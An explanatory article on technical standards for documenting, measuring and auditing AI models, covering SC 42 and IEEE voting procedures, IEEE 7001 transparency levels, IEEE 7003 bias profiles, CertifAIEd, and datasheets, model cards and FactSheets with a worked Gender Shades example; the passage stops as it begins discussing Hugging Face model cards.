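# Technical standards for documenting, measuring and auditing AI models, and the bodies that write them

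## What technical standards are and who writes them for AI

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out common terms, measures, methods or requirements. Standards specify the width of a bolt head, the size of a sheet of paper and the way a laboratory measures antimony in steel. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover how a developer describes a model, how a tester measures and reports its performance, and how an outsider checks the model or the organisation behind it.

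Such standards help buyers compare models. Suppose two firms each advertise a skin-cancer classifier with 95% accuracy. One firm may have counted correct answers over all its test images, while the other averaged the success rates for each diagnosis. If 95 of every 100 images in the first firm's test show harmless moles, a program that always answers "harmless" would also score 95% but find no cancers. A buyer can compare the two figures only if both firms computed them the same way and disclosed what they tested on.

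Standards bodies began working on AI about ten years ago. The standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, opened its first projects on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created a joint committee on AI in 2017, and their European counterparts did the same in 2021.

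### Four kinds of standard

Documents called standards serve different purposes. A vocabulary standard sets out what terms mean. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, for example, defines the basic concepts of AI so that later documents can reuse the definitions. A measurement or test-method standard specifies how to obtain a result. ISO/IEC TS 4213, also published in 2022, covers how to assess machine-learning models that sort items into classes.

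A management system standard applies to an organisation rather than a product. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a management system that governs AI. Other standards apply to auditors, such as ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

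These differences matter whenever a company announces that it "meets the standard". A vocabulary standard defines terms and has no requirements that a company could fail. A test method need not include a pass mark, so a company can follow it fully even if the model it tests is weak. Conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence about how a company runs its AI work, but only indirect evidence about the models it sells.

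Like ISO and IEC, IEEE publishes vocabularies and test methods for AI, including IEEE 2802 on terms for AI-based medical devices and IEEE 3129 on robustness tests for image recognition.

### The bodies and their votes

The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually shortened to SC 42. According to its parent committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 originated in a resolution at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok and first met in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat.

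The members of SC 42 are countries, each represented by a national standards body such as DIN in Germany or BSI in the United Kingdom. The ISO/IEC *Directives* (2026), the rules for ISO and IEC technical work, give each country one vote. Participating members, or P-members, commit to voting and contributing to meetings. Observing members receive the documents and may comment. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members.

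The people who draft a standard are mostly not the people who approve it. National bodies appoint experts to the working groups that write the drafts, and these experts act in a personal capacity, not as delegates. How a country votes on a draft is typically decided by a "mirror committee" at home, which can include companies, researchers, public authorities and other interested parties. How open these committees are in practice is disputed.

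Outside organisations can take part as liaisons. They comment on drafts, and those in the highest category may also appoint experts and propose new projects, but none can vote. SC 42 had eight liaisons in the highest category in December 2020. By June 2026 ISO listed 26, including the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons and IEEE.

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) works without national delegations. Its *Standards Board Bylaws* provide for two methods of participation, and each project uses one. Under the individual method, people take part based on their own qualifications and experience. Under the entity method, the members are organisations, such as companies, government agencies and universities. Their representatives may act on instructions, and an organisation must join IEEE SA before it can vote in the working group.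 A company can therefore vote directly in an IEEE entity project, whereas it has to persuade a national committee to influence SC 42.

Once an IEEE working group has agreed on a draft, it goes to a ballot of everyone who has expressed interest in the standard, whether or not they helped to draft it (IEEE, 2023). At least 75% must approve, and the drafters must consider every negative vote that comes with comments, even after approval reaches 75%. The IEEE SA Standards Board then votes, again with a 75% threshold. The board's bylaws forbid any single interest from dominating. Participants must disclose their employer and anyone else who pays for their participation. If the board finds that one party dominates a group, the default remedy is to merge the votes of that party's affiliates into one.

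The European equivalent of SC 42 is JTC 21, a joint committee of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). The Danish standards body runs its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* overview, JTC 21 adopts suitable documents from SC 42 and other international committees and produces its own, to serve European markets and support EU law.

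National delegations vote here too, one per country, but population also counts. According to *Understanding the CEN standardization process* (Pargana and Frankowska, 2024), a training course for committee officers, a CEN draft passes if 55% of the votes are in favour and the countries in favour hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Germany's vote therefore counts for more than Malta's, unlike in SC 42. ISO and IEC members can choose whether to adopt an international standard nationally, whereas CEN members must publish a European Standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

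The European Commission attends JTC 21 as an observer without a vote, but it can request standards to support a law, as it has done for AI. For requested work, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* requires a second count that includes only "Blue-type Members", and the second count prevails if the two disagree. CEN and CENELEC introduced it to comply with a 2022 change in EU law that reserves such decisions for national bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area.

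The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is often listed with these bodies, but it is a government institute within the Department of Commerce. It publishes guidance under its own name after public comment, without a ballot of countries or companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, for example, is voluntary guidance. Since 2025, NIST has also been preparing "zero drafts", early texts that it writes with public input and offers to standards bodies as a starting point. The American vote in SC 42 belongs to ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, rather than to NIST.

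### How a draft becomes an international standard

The management system standard ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates the route well because ISO/IEC JTC 1 recorded its early steps. In October 2019 SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea. In April 2020 the committee approved a justification study, an extra step required for management system standards. By October 2020 it had an approved project, which it assigned to its working group on foundational standards. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, a little over three years later.

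In between, a draft moves through a fixed series of stages. The conditions below are those in the 2026 edition of the *Directives*.

| Stage | Document | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the P-members voting agree, and at least five of them nominate experts (four in committees with 16 or fewer P-members) |
| Preparatory | Working draft | The experts in the working group reach consensus |
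| Committee | Committee draft | Members comment, normally for eight weeks a round, until the chair finds consensus |
| Enquiry | Draft international standard (DIS) | National bodies approve it in a 12-week ballot |
| Approval | Final draft international standard (FDIS) | National bodies approve it in a six-week ballot |
| Publication | International standard | The central office corrects remaining errors and publishes |

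In this setting, consensus means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that has tried to take every party's views into account. It does not require unanimity. The chair and the other committee leaders judge whether it exists, and the *Directives* state that sustained opposition is not a veto. The leaders must hear the opponents and try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they can proceed if they fail. The opponents can then appeal. If the chair is unsure whether a revised committee draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter.

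At the enquiry stage, voting extends beyond the committee to every national body in ISO and IEC, including those that took no part in the drafting. To pass, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes from P-members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. ISO (2026) summarises this rule as approval by at least 75% of the member bodies casting a vote. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

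For example, if 30 P-members vote and split 21 to 9, the draft passes the two-thirds test with 70% in favour. But if nobody else votes, the draft fails because 30% of all votes are negative. If ten other countries also vote in favour, the negative share drops to 9 in 40, or 22.5%, and the draft passes. If the P-members instead split 18 to 12, only 60% of them are in favour, and the draft fails however many other countries support it.

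A draft that passes the enquiry and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it, and the final draft must pass the same two-part test. National bodies can only accept or reject the final draft, and the committee keeps any technical comments for the next revision.

The *Directives* also require the central office to cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, subject to a single extension of up to 12 months for an international standard. An IEEE project authorisation lasts four years. These limits are tight for a committee that must hear from dozens of countries, but long compared with the pace of AI development.

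### Standards, specifications and reports

Besides international standards, SC 42 publishes technical specifications (TS), usually when a subject is still developing. A specification may contain requirements, as a full standard does, but it skips the enquiry ballot and needs approval from only two-thirds of the P-members voting. A committee can also publish a draft standard as a specification if the draft fails its ballot. TS 4213, on classification, began as a specification, and by June 2026 SC 42 had a draft of a full standard to follow it. The draft also covers regression, clustering and recommendation.

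A technical report (TR) is only informative. It can survey the state of the art or explain the reasons for a requirement in another document, but it cannot contain requirements or recommendations, so a company cannot comply with one. Publishing it requires only a simple majority of the P-members voting. IEEE makes a similar distinction in its titles. A "standard" contains mandatory requirements, a "recommended practice" states what IEEE prefers, and a "guide" offers options.

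ISO's totals for AI standards include all of these document types, and a good part of their growth consists of provisional or explanatory texts. In December 2020 SC 42 had six published documents and 22 in development. ISO's catalogue of June 2026 listed 43 published and 49 in development. Five of the 43 deal with big data in general. Of the 49 projects, 18 were technical specifications and eight were technical reports, so more than half were not on course to become full international standards. Another four were amendments to existing standards.

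### Checking that someone meets a standard

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. If a company tests its own tool for sorting emergency patients by urgency and declares the result, that is first-party assessment. If a hospital examines the tool before buying it, that is second-party assessment. If an independent body with no stake in the sale does the work, that is third-party assessment. The maker usually has the best access to the system but also the strongest motive to be lenient, which is the main argument for paying an outsider.

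An audit is a systematic, documented check of evidence against stated criteria. Any of the three parties can perform one, and many companies employ internal auditors. Without agreed written criteria, two competent auditors can reach different verdicts on the same system and have no way to settle who is right.

Certification is a written attestation by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets the requirements, so a company cannot certify itself. Accreditation is the formal recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent to do its work.

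For AI management systems, an accreditation body, usually one per country, assesses a certification body against ISO/IEC 42006 and related standards. The certification body audits the company against ISO/IEC 42001 and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The hospital sees only this certificate. Certification bodies can often operate without accreditation, so a careful buyer checks who issued the certificate and which body, if any, accredited the issuer. The certificate covers the company's management system and does not show how often the tool misjudges a patient.

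A harmonised standard is a European standard that a body such as CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU's 2024 AI Act relies on this mechanism. An SC 42 document would provide this presumption only if JTC 21 turned it into a European standard and the Commission cited it. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a maker who departs from it has to show by other evidence that the product meets the law.

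## IEEE standards on transparency, bias and testing (2016 to 2026)

IEEE launched its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in April 2016, the year before ISO and IEC created SC 42. Horizon, a British research institute, reports in its news item *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* that the initiative aimed to make designers and manufacturers consider human well-being. The initiative's main publication, *Ethically Aligned Design*, is a set of principles first published in 2016 and revised in 2019. The survey *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) reports that more than 100 experts contributed to the document and that it deals more with research than with industrial practice.

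A company can endorse transparency as a principle without changing its products, and critics have no agreed way to show that it has fallen short. *Ethically Aligned Design* recommended new standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", in a passage that *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (2020) quotes. The same wording became the scope of an IEEE project.

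That project was P7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. The "P" marks a project that has not yet become a standard. IEEE authorised P7001 in 2016 along with P7000, on ethical concerns during design, and authorised more projects in 2017, according to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). By January 2026 IEEE listed nine published documents numbered from 7000 to 7014. Besides transparency and bias, they cover subjects such as data privacy, employers' handling of staff data, fail-safe design and machines that imitate empathy. Some early projects have taken much longer. P7008, on systems that nudge their users' behaviour, dates from 2017 and was still listed as a project.

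IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes how a design team can turn values into product requirements. The team consults the people the product will affect, identifies the values at stake and ranks them. It then translates the values into requirements and the requirements into technical controls, and keeps records that connect all three. For a care robot, privacy might lead to a requirement that video never leave the home, and then to a design that processes images on the robot.

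The standard does not prescribe the values. A team could therefore follow it and still miss the risks that a law addresses, as Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Watch*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE 7001, also from 2021, applies to robots and to software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. The details below come from *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes the July 2021 draft, so the published standard may differ in places. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked in the United Kingdom, and the others worked in the United States, Japan, Canada and Sweden.

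The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and in a form the stakeholder can understand. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

An engineer and a patient need different information, so the standard sets separate requirements for five groups:

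- **Users** need to understand what the system is doing and why.
- **The general public and bystanders** need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects about them.
- **Safety certification agencies** need evidence of how the maker tested the system. At higher levels this can include source code and the origin of the training data.
- **Accident investigators** need a record of what happened, much like an aircraft's flight recorder.
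- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** need to see how the company managed quality and ethical risk.

Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable). Each level requires a particular feature or document, and the assessor checks whether it is demonstrably there. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed product of the time would already have, and made the higher levels progressively harder. The result is a "system transparency assessment", which gives a level and the supporting evidence for each group, but no overall score.

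Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the method on RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot that runs over the internet, and motorised limbs. The table shows abbreviated requirements for two of the five groups.

| Level | Users | RoboTED | Accident investigators | RoboTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Yes | Recording of the situation before and during an accident | Yes |
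| 2 | Manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | Yes | Time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements | Yes |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | No | Log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | No |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | No | Log that also includes the reasons for those decisions | No |
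| 5 | Not defined | – | Tools for visualising the log | No |

RoboTED therefore gets levels 1 and 2 for users and level 2 for accident investigators. The assessment lists both levels for users because a maker may skip a level on that scale, for example by offering the interactive guide without the manual. The investigators' scale is cumulative, so level 2 includes level 1.

The second result depends on the assumption that the maker added a recorder after an earlier ethical risk assessment. That assessment had found that the bear kept no log of events, which made an accident all but impossible to investigate. Without a recorder, the bear would score 0 for investigators.

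A company can also use the scales before it builds anything, to specify how transparent the product should be. In another fictional example, a maker of vacuum-cleaning robots for hospitals chooses level 3 for accident investigators. It records that levels 4 and 5 are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

The standard does not specify which level is enough. That depends on the harm the system could do, and Winfield and colleagues recommend using an ethical risk assessment to choose the level. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a user manual can suffice. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to state only that a system "is compliant". A buyer would learn more by asking for the level reached for each group.

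The yes-or-no test makes transparency auditable, but it measures whether a feature exists, not whether it helps anyone understand the system. Explanations can also make people over-confident in a model, according to research cited by Winfield and colleagues. More disclosure can conflict with security and privacy. An explanation of RoboTED's behaviour, for example, might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

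In 2021 ordinary robots could not provide the "why" and "what if" functions. Language models can now answer such questions fluently, but fluency is not enough to reach these levels, because the definition requires the answer to be honest and relevant to the actual causes. An assessor cannot establish that by reading the answer.

### What IEEE 7003 requires on bias

The bias standard, IEEE 7003-2024, took seven years. IEEE's board approved it on 11 December 2024, and IEEE (2025) published it on 24 January 2025, with a free PDF. Gerlinde Weger, who chaired the working group, says in IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias* that the bias in facial recognition systems was probably unintentional and that a more diverse team would likely have found it before launch.

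The standard uses "bias" as a neutral term. An algorithm that treats groups differently is biased, but there may be a good reason for the difference, as when a medical system recommends different procedures for men and women. The standard deals with bias that is unjustified or inappropriate for the system's purpose.

Its central document is the "bias profile", a record of every decision about bias from the first design to the system's retirement. The law firm DLA Piper sets out the main steps in *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025). The organisation identifies the people who influence the system and those it affects, and assesses the risks to each group. It checks whether the data represent them adequately and documents what it included or left out. After release, it monitors for drift, meaning changes in the incoming data or in the relationship between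 the inputs and the outcome. It also tells users what the system is for and what its limits are.

Postcodes may act as a proxy for ethnicity in a credit model trained without ethnicity data if ethnic groups live in different areas. According to Soler Garrido and colleagues, the January 2022 draft already covered such proxies, as well as test scenarios for the different settings in which people would use the system. Other provisions concern the choice of validation data and the boundaries within which the developer has validated the algorithm. For example, a model that a lender tested on mortgage applicants in one country should not be used for student loans in another without further validation.

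IEEE 7003 is mainly a process standard. The draft required developers to choose bias metrics and justify the choice, guided by a series of questions. They also had to document any remaining bias and their reasons for accepting it. Readers of a bias profile can therefore see what a company tested and tolerated, but may still disagree with the company about how much bias is acceptable.

### The CertifAIEd programme

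IEEE also runs a certification programme, which developed alongside the 7000 series. The Next Web (2020) dates its forerunner, the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), to October 2018. ECPAIS aimed to create public marks showing that independent experts considered a system safe or trustworthy. The first criteria covered accountability, transparency and bias, and IEEE later added privacy. The programme is now called CertifAIEd and certifies professionals as well as products. A professional certificate shows that the holder has taken a course and passed an exam, but it does not cover the systems they work on.

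IEEE's guide for developers describes four phases of product certification. First, the developer and an assessor authorised by IEEE agree on the scope. They then go through 26 ethical values, such as dignity and fairness, and consider how the product might support or undermine each. The likelihood and severity of potential harms determine which of the four sets of criteria apply. In the third phase, the developer collects evidence, such as system diagrams or meeting minutes, and compiles it into a "Case for Ethics". Finally, a separate certifier reviews the case, writes a report on each criterion and decides whether to grant the mark.

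IEEE (2022) published bias criteria for assessors to use. They list six factors that help control harmful bias, including clear aims and continuous monitoring, and one that hinders this control, a lack of transparency about decisions. Low-impact products must meet the fewest criteria, while products that could harm people's health, safety or welfare must meet them all.

Most of these criteria use a scale from 1 ("does not meet requirements") to 5 ("excels baseline requirements"). The usual pass mark is 3, though an especially risky element may need a higher score. One criterion concerns protected characteristics such as race and sex. The developer must list the ones the system uses, justify each use and show that it explored alternatives. It must also explain what would happen if the system did not use them. An assessor then scores the evidence.

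Another criterion requires the developer to set the level of bias at which it will intervene in a system. The developer must justify this threshold, but the criteria do not prescribe a figure, so two products with the same mark may have different thresholds.

The bias criteria came from a group of ten experts, who held 16 workshops. The criteria document states that it is not an IEEE standard or a consensus standard of any kind. CertifAIEd is therefore a third-party assessment against IEEE's own criteria, and its mark does not certify conformity with IEEE 7001 or 7003.

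### Standards for testing particular products

Other IEEE documents cover particular types of AI, and several describe tests that produce numbers. The table gives their position in IEEE's January 2026 portfolio list, except for the fairness standard.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2801 | Quality management of datasets for medical AI | Recommended practice, 2022 |
| IEEE 2802 | Terms for evaluating the performance and safety of AI medical devices | Standard, 2022 |
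| IEEE 3129 | Robustness of image recognition services | Standard, 2023 |
| IEEE 3168 | Robustness of language-processing services | Standard, 2024 |
| IEEE 3198 | Fairness of machine learning | Standard, 2025 |
| P3419 | Criteria for evaluating large language models, including models that handle other media | Project |
| P3119 | How governments should buy AI and automated decision systems | Project |

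The list still showed the fairness standard as a project eight months after IEEE published it, so P3419 and P3119 may also be further along than the list shows. It has no entry for P3396, a project on AI risk and trustworthiness.

IEEE 2801 covers the data behind a medical device, and IEEE 2802 gives manufacturers and testers common terms for qualities, datasets and uses. Neither document measures a device's accuracy, but both affect whether two makers' accuracy figures are comparable.

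IEEE 3129 sets out how to test image recognition services on imperfect pictures. It provides indicators for common corruptions, such as blur or noise, and for adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an image to cause an error. For example, a tester could run the same photographs through a service before and after blurring them. If accuracy falls from 95% to 76%, the service has lost a fifth of its correct answers.

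IEEE authorised work on the fairness standard in November 2022, approved the standard in February 2025 and published it that May. According to IEEE (2025), it classifies the causes of unfairness, presents widely used definitions of fairness and specifies how to calculate metrics for each definition. It also contains test cases with detailed conditions and procedures.

The choice of definition matters because a model can be fair under one and unfair under another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay it. A model that predicts perfectly approves exactly those 100 people. This is fair if fairness means treating reliable borrowers equally, but unfair if it means equal approval rates, because the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. To approve 50 of each, the lender would have to turn down ten men who would repay and accept ten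 women who would not.

A standard calculation lets outsiders check the figure a company reports for either definition of fairness. The choice between definitions depends on law and values, so a company could use IEEE 3198 to calculate the figure and IEEE 7003 to document why it chose that definition.

### How the documents compare with the AI Act

The most detailed outside review of IEEE's AI standards is the 2023 report by Soler Garrido and colleagues at the JRC. The AI Act was still under negotiation, and the Commission wanted to know which existing documents could help providers of high-risk systems comply with it. The team reviewed five IEEE standards or drafts and three sets of ECPAIS criteria against the Commission's proposal of April 2021.

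Two experts assessed each document independently, using a common questionnaire, and then met to agree on a result. They rated general qualities, such as maturity and level of detail, with a three-colour code. They also scored how well the document covered each relevant article of the proposal, on a scale up to 1. The score approximates breadth multiplied by depth, so a document that covered three quarters of an article at three quarters of the ideal depth would score about 0.56. Different experts then compared the most relevant IEEE documents with the work of ISO and IEC.

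| Requirement in the AI Act proposal | Best IEEE score | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | 0.75 | P7001 |
| Data and data governance | 0.60 | P7003 |
| Risk management | 0.56 | IEEE 7000 and P7003 |
| Human oversight | 0.56 | ECPAIS accountability criteria |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 0.50 | P2841, on evaluating deep learning |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.38 | ECPAIS transparency criteria |
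| Quality management system | 0.38 | ECPAIS accountability and bias criteria |

The transparency standard, P7001, did best on record-keeping, where its requirements for accident investigators closely match the law's logging requirements. The team found no other standard with comparable guidance on logging an AI system's decisions and internal events. P7001 scored only 0.22 on the article about transparency, which lists specific items for a product's instructions for use, while P7001 is mostly about explaining a system's behaviour.

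The reviewers considered the IEEE draft on bias well ahead of its ISO/IEC counterparts. A technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, described sources of bias and ways to measure it but set no requirements. A planned specification on treating bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, was little more than an outline. The two approaches were also complementary, because the ISO/IEC report classifies bias by origin, such as people, data or engineering, while the IEEE draft classifies it by mechanism, such as omission or skew.

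IEEE 7000 concerns the design of a product and its effects on people, whereas ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, mainly helps an organisation manage the risks it faces itself. This makes IEEE 7000 closer to what the AI Act requires, but it covers only the early design stages, and the Act requires risk management throughout a product's life.

ISO and IEC were ahead of IEEE on testing. IEEE published P2841 as a recommended practice in 2022. It covered a wide range of possible failures in deep learning but gave few concrete techniques. The ISO/IEC documents on robustness and classification performance had more technical detail.

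P7001 specifies what a system should be able to explain but not how, and the draft ISO/IEC specification on explainability, TS 6254, listed techniques without comparing their maturity. According to the draft, researchers do not know whether the explanations some methods produce reflect how the system reached its decision. The documents also gave little guidance on how a person can intervene in a running system or take control of it.

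The reviewers were more critical of the certification criteria, and judged about half of the accountability criteria to be repetitive, vague or not directly applicable to the law's requirements for high-risk systems. Words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" left much to the assessor's judgment. After the review, IEEE published a fuller assessment process, which may have fixed part of this problem.

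The scores are expert judgements, and Soler Garrido and colleagues warn against relying on them alone. At the time of the scoring, P7001 and P7003 were drafts, and parts of P7003, including its treatment of fairness metrics, were undeveloped. Lawmakers also changed the AI Act later. The comparison is therefore better evidence of where IEEE's work was strong than of how far following that work would bring a company into compliance with the law today.

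### Use in law and certification

The JRC team recommended that European standards bodies draw on all three leading IEEE documents (7000, P7001 and P7003). A company that follows IEEE 7003 gains no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, although its bias profile could serve as evidence. DLA Piper tells clients that parts of the standard may help them comply with the AI Act and with Colorado's AI law.

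IEEE 7000 has gone furthest towards adoption by other standards bodies. By 2023 it had some practical use, according to the JRC team, and ISO and IEC were adopting it as standard 24748-7000.

Publications on AI auditing and governance also cite the standards. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI audits, cites IEEE 7001, 7002 and 7003. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), which connects regulation with standards and certification, cites IEEE 7001, CertifAIEd and the fairness project. These citations are evidence that specialists know the documents, but not of how many companies have scored a product against them.

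*The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics* describes how the certification programme applies in the City of Vienna. The institution seeking certification gives a trusted authority detailed information about a specific system and receives a certificate if the system meets the criteria. IEEE lists certified products in a public registry, where buyers can check a vendor's claim.

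## Datasheets, model cards and factsheets (2018 to 2024)

While IEEE's early working groups were still drafting, researchers proposed shorter documents that a developer could fill in immediately. Three of these proposals appeared in 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) introduced a form for the data used to train and test models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by a group mostly from Google, introduced one for the trained model. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM Research, covered the finished service that a customer uses. No standards body had agreed on these forms, but later standards drew on all three.

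| | Datasheet | Model card | FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | A dataset | A trained model | An AI service, which may combine several models |
| Who fills it in | The dataset's creators | Whoever releases the model | The supplier |
| Main readers | People deciding whether to use the dataset | Developers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by the model | Customers, mostly software developers |
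| Fields | Motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, maintenance | Model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations | Purpose, basic performance, safety, security, lineage |

### Datasheets

A capacitor comes with a manufacturer's datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Datasets had no equivalent, even though a model can reproduce the biases in its data. Gebru and colleagues cite Amazon, which cancelled an automated hiring system because it amplified gender bias in the technology industry.

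The datasheet form by Gebru and colleagues has 56 questions, by the count in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*. For example, creators state whether the data are a sample and, if so, of what, whether the people in the dataset consented, and which tasks the dataset is unsuitable for. They read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also opposed automating the form, because they wanted creators to reflect on what they were doing.

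The researchers refined the questions for about a year, partly with product teams at two large US technology companies. Teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers removed that section and covered the subject in the others. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones that a creator could answer without making a legal judgement.

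By January 2020, Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to pilot datasheets internally. The main obstacle was the work they required. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) contains datasheets for three popular datasets, concludes that the approach does not scale with limited resources, and proposes a shorter "data brief" for wider use.

The comparison with electronics is imperfect because dataset creators had no agreed tests to cite. IEC standards specify how to test a component, so a capacitor's datasheet can report the results of those tests. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

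### Model cards

Mitchell and colleagues wanted to expose uneven performance before release, because it had often been discovered only after it harmed people. They cite commercial recognition systems that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

A model card is one or two pages long. Its "intended use" section lists both suitable and unsuitable uses. Under "factors", the developer names the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect the model's performance, such as age, type of camera or lighting. The "metrics" section explains the choice of measures and any threshold used to turn a score into a decision. Developers who cannot disclose their training data may give only basic details about it.

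The "quantitative analyses" section gives the test results for each factor, then for combinations of factors such as age and gender. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. It shows that when the program classified a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also states that the program is not suitable for detecting emotions and that the test data had no labels for skin type.

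### The same result, split by group

The smile detector's card presents its group results only as charts, but an outside audit from the same year gives numbers. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as female or male, using photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's program misclassified 12.1% of them. A brief product description might give only that figure, while a model card would include the whole table of group results.

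| Group | Share of test set | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 12.1% |
| Women | 44.6% | 20.3% |
| Men | 55.4% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned people | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.3% |

The program failed for 34.7% of darker-skinned women, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women and about 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Splitting the results by gender alone would have hidden much of this difference, because the failure rate for women overall was 20.3%.

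The overall rate is the average of the last four rows, weighted by each group's share of the test set:

0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1

Darker-skinned women account for 7.4 of those 12.1 percentage points, or about 61% of the errors, although they make up only a fifth of the test set.

The overall error rate therefore depends on who is in the test set. In IJB-A, an older collection of faces that *Gender Shades* also examines, 59.4% of the people are lighter-skinned men and 4.4% are darker-skinned women. If the program's error rate for each group stayed the same on IJB-A, its overall rate would be about 5%. A card needs a section on evaluation data because a supplier could more than halve the overall rate by changing the test photographs.

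When Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in 2017, none of the three suppliers reported results on existing benchmarks for this task in their documentation. Microsoft's documentation stated that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise".

### FactSheets and the supplier's declaration

Arnold and colleagues based factsheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which is used in industries such as telecommunications and transport. The declaration is a written assurance that a product meets a standard or technical regulation. The supplier usually does the testing itself, so this is first-party assessment.

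The IBM team chose to document the service because customers rarely deal with a single model. A speech translation service, for instance, may chain together models for recognition, translation and speech synthesis, and the service can be unsafe even if each model is safe. The customers are also often software developers who know less about machine learning than the supplier. Suppliers would issue a new FactSheet whenever the service changed, and could add test results to an existing one but never remove any.

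The sample FactSheet describes a fictitious fingerprint service. The supplier reports an equal error rate of 3.7%, meaning that at one setting the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are both 3.7%. It discloses that the service works less well for children and people with a history of manual labour, and that anyone harmed has no means of redress. It also reports that a fairness test found no systematic differences among its own employees and other office workers in its building, but this test probably left out people with a history of manual labour. The supplier describes how it monitors performance over time only as "Proprietary", an answer the form allows.

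Arnold and colleagues wanted precise common specifications for metrics and test conditions, so that suppliers could not pick flattering ones, customers could repeat the tests, and most services would not need third-party testing. A declaration of conformity refers to a standard, but AI services had no standard test protocols in 2018. They expected suppliers, customers, standards bodies and civil society to develop these protocols together.

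### What developers filled in

Model cards spread furthest on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The card is the introductory text on each model's page, and Hugging Face provides a template and guidelines for writing it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the main evidence on how developers used the cards. The researchers, two of whom worked for Hugging Face, collected every card on the platform as of 1 October 2022.

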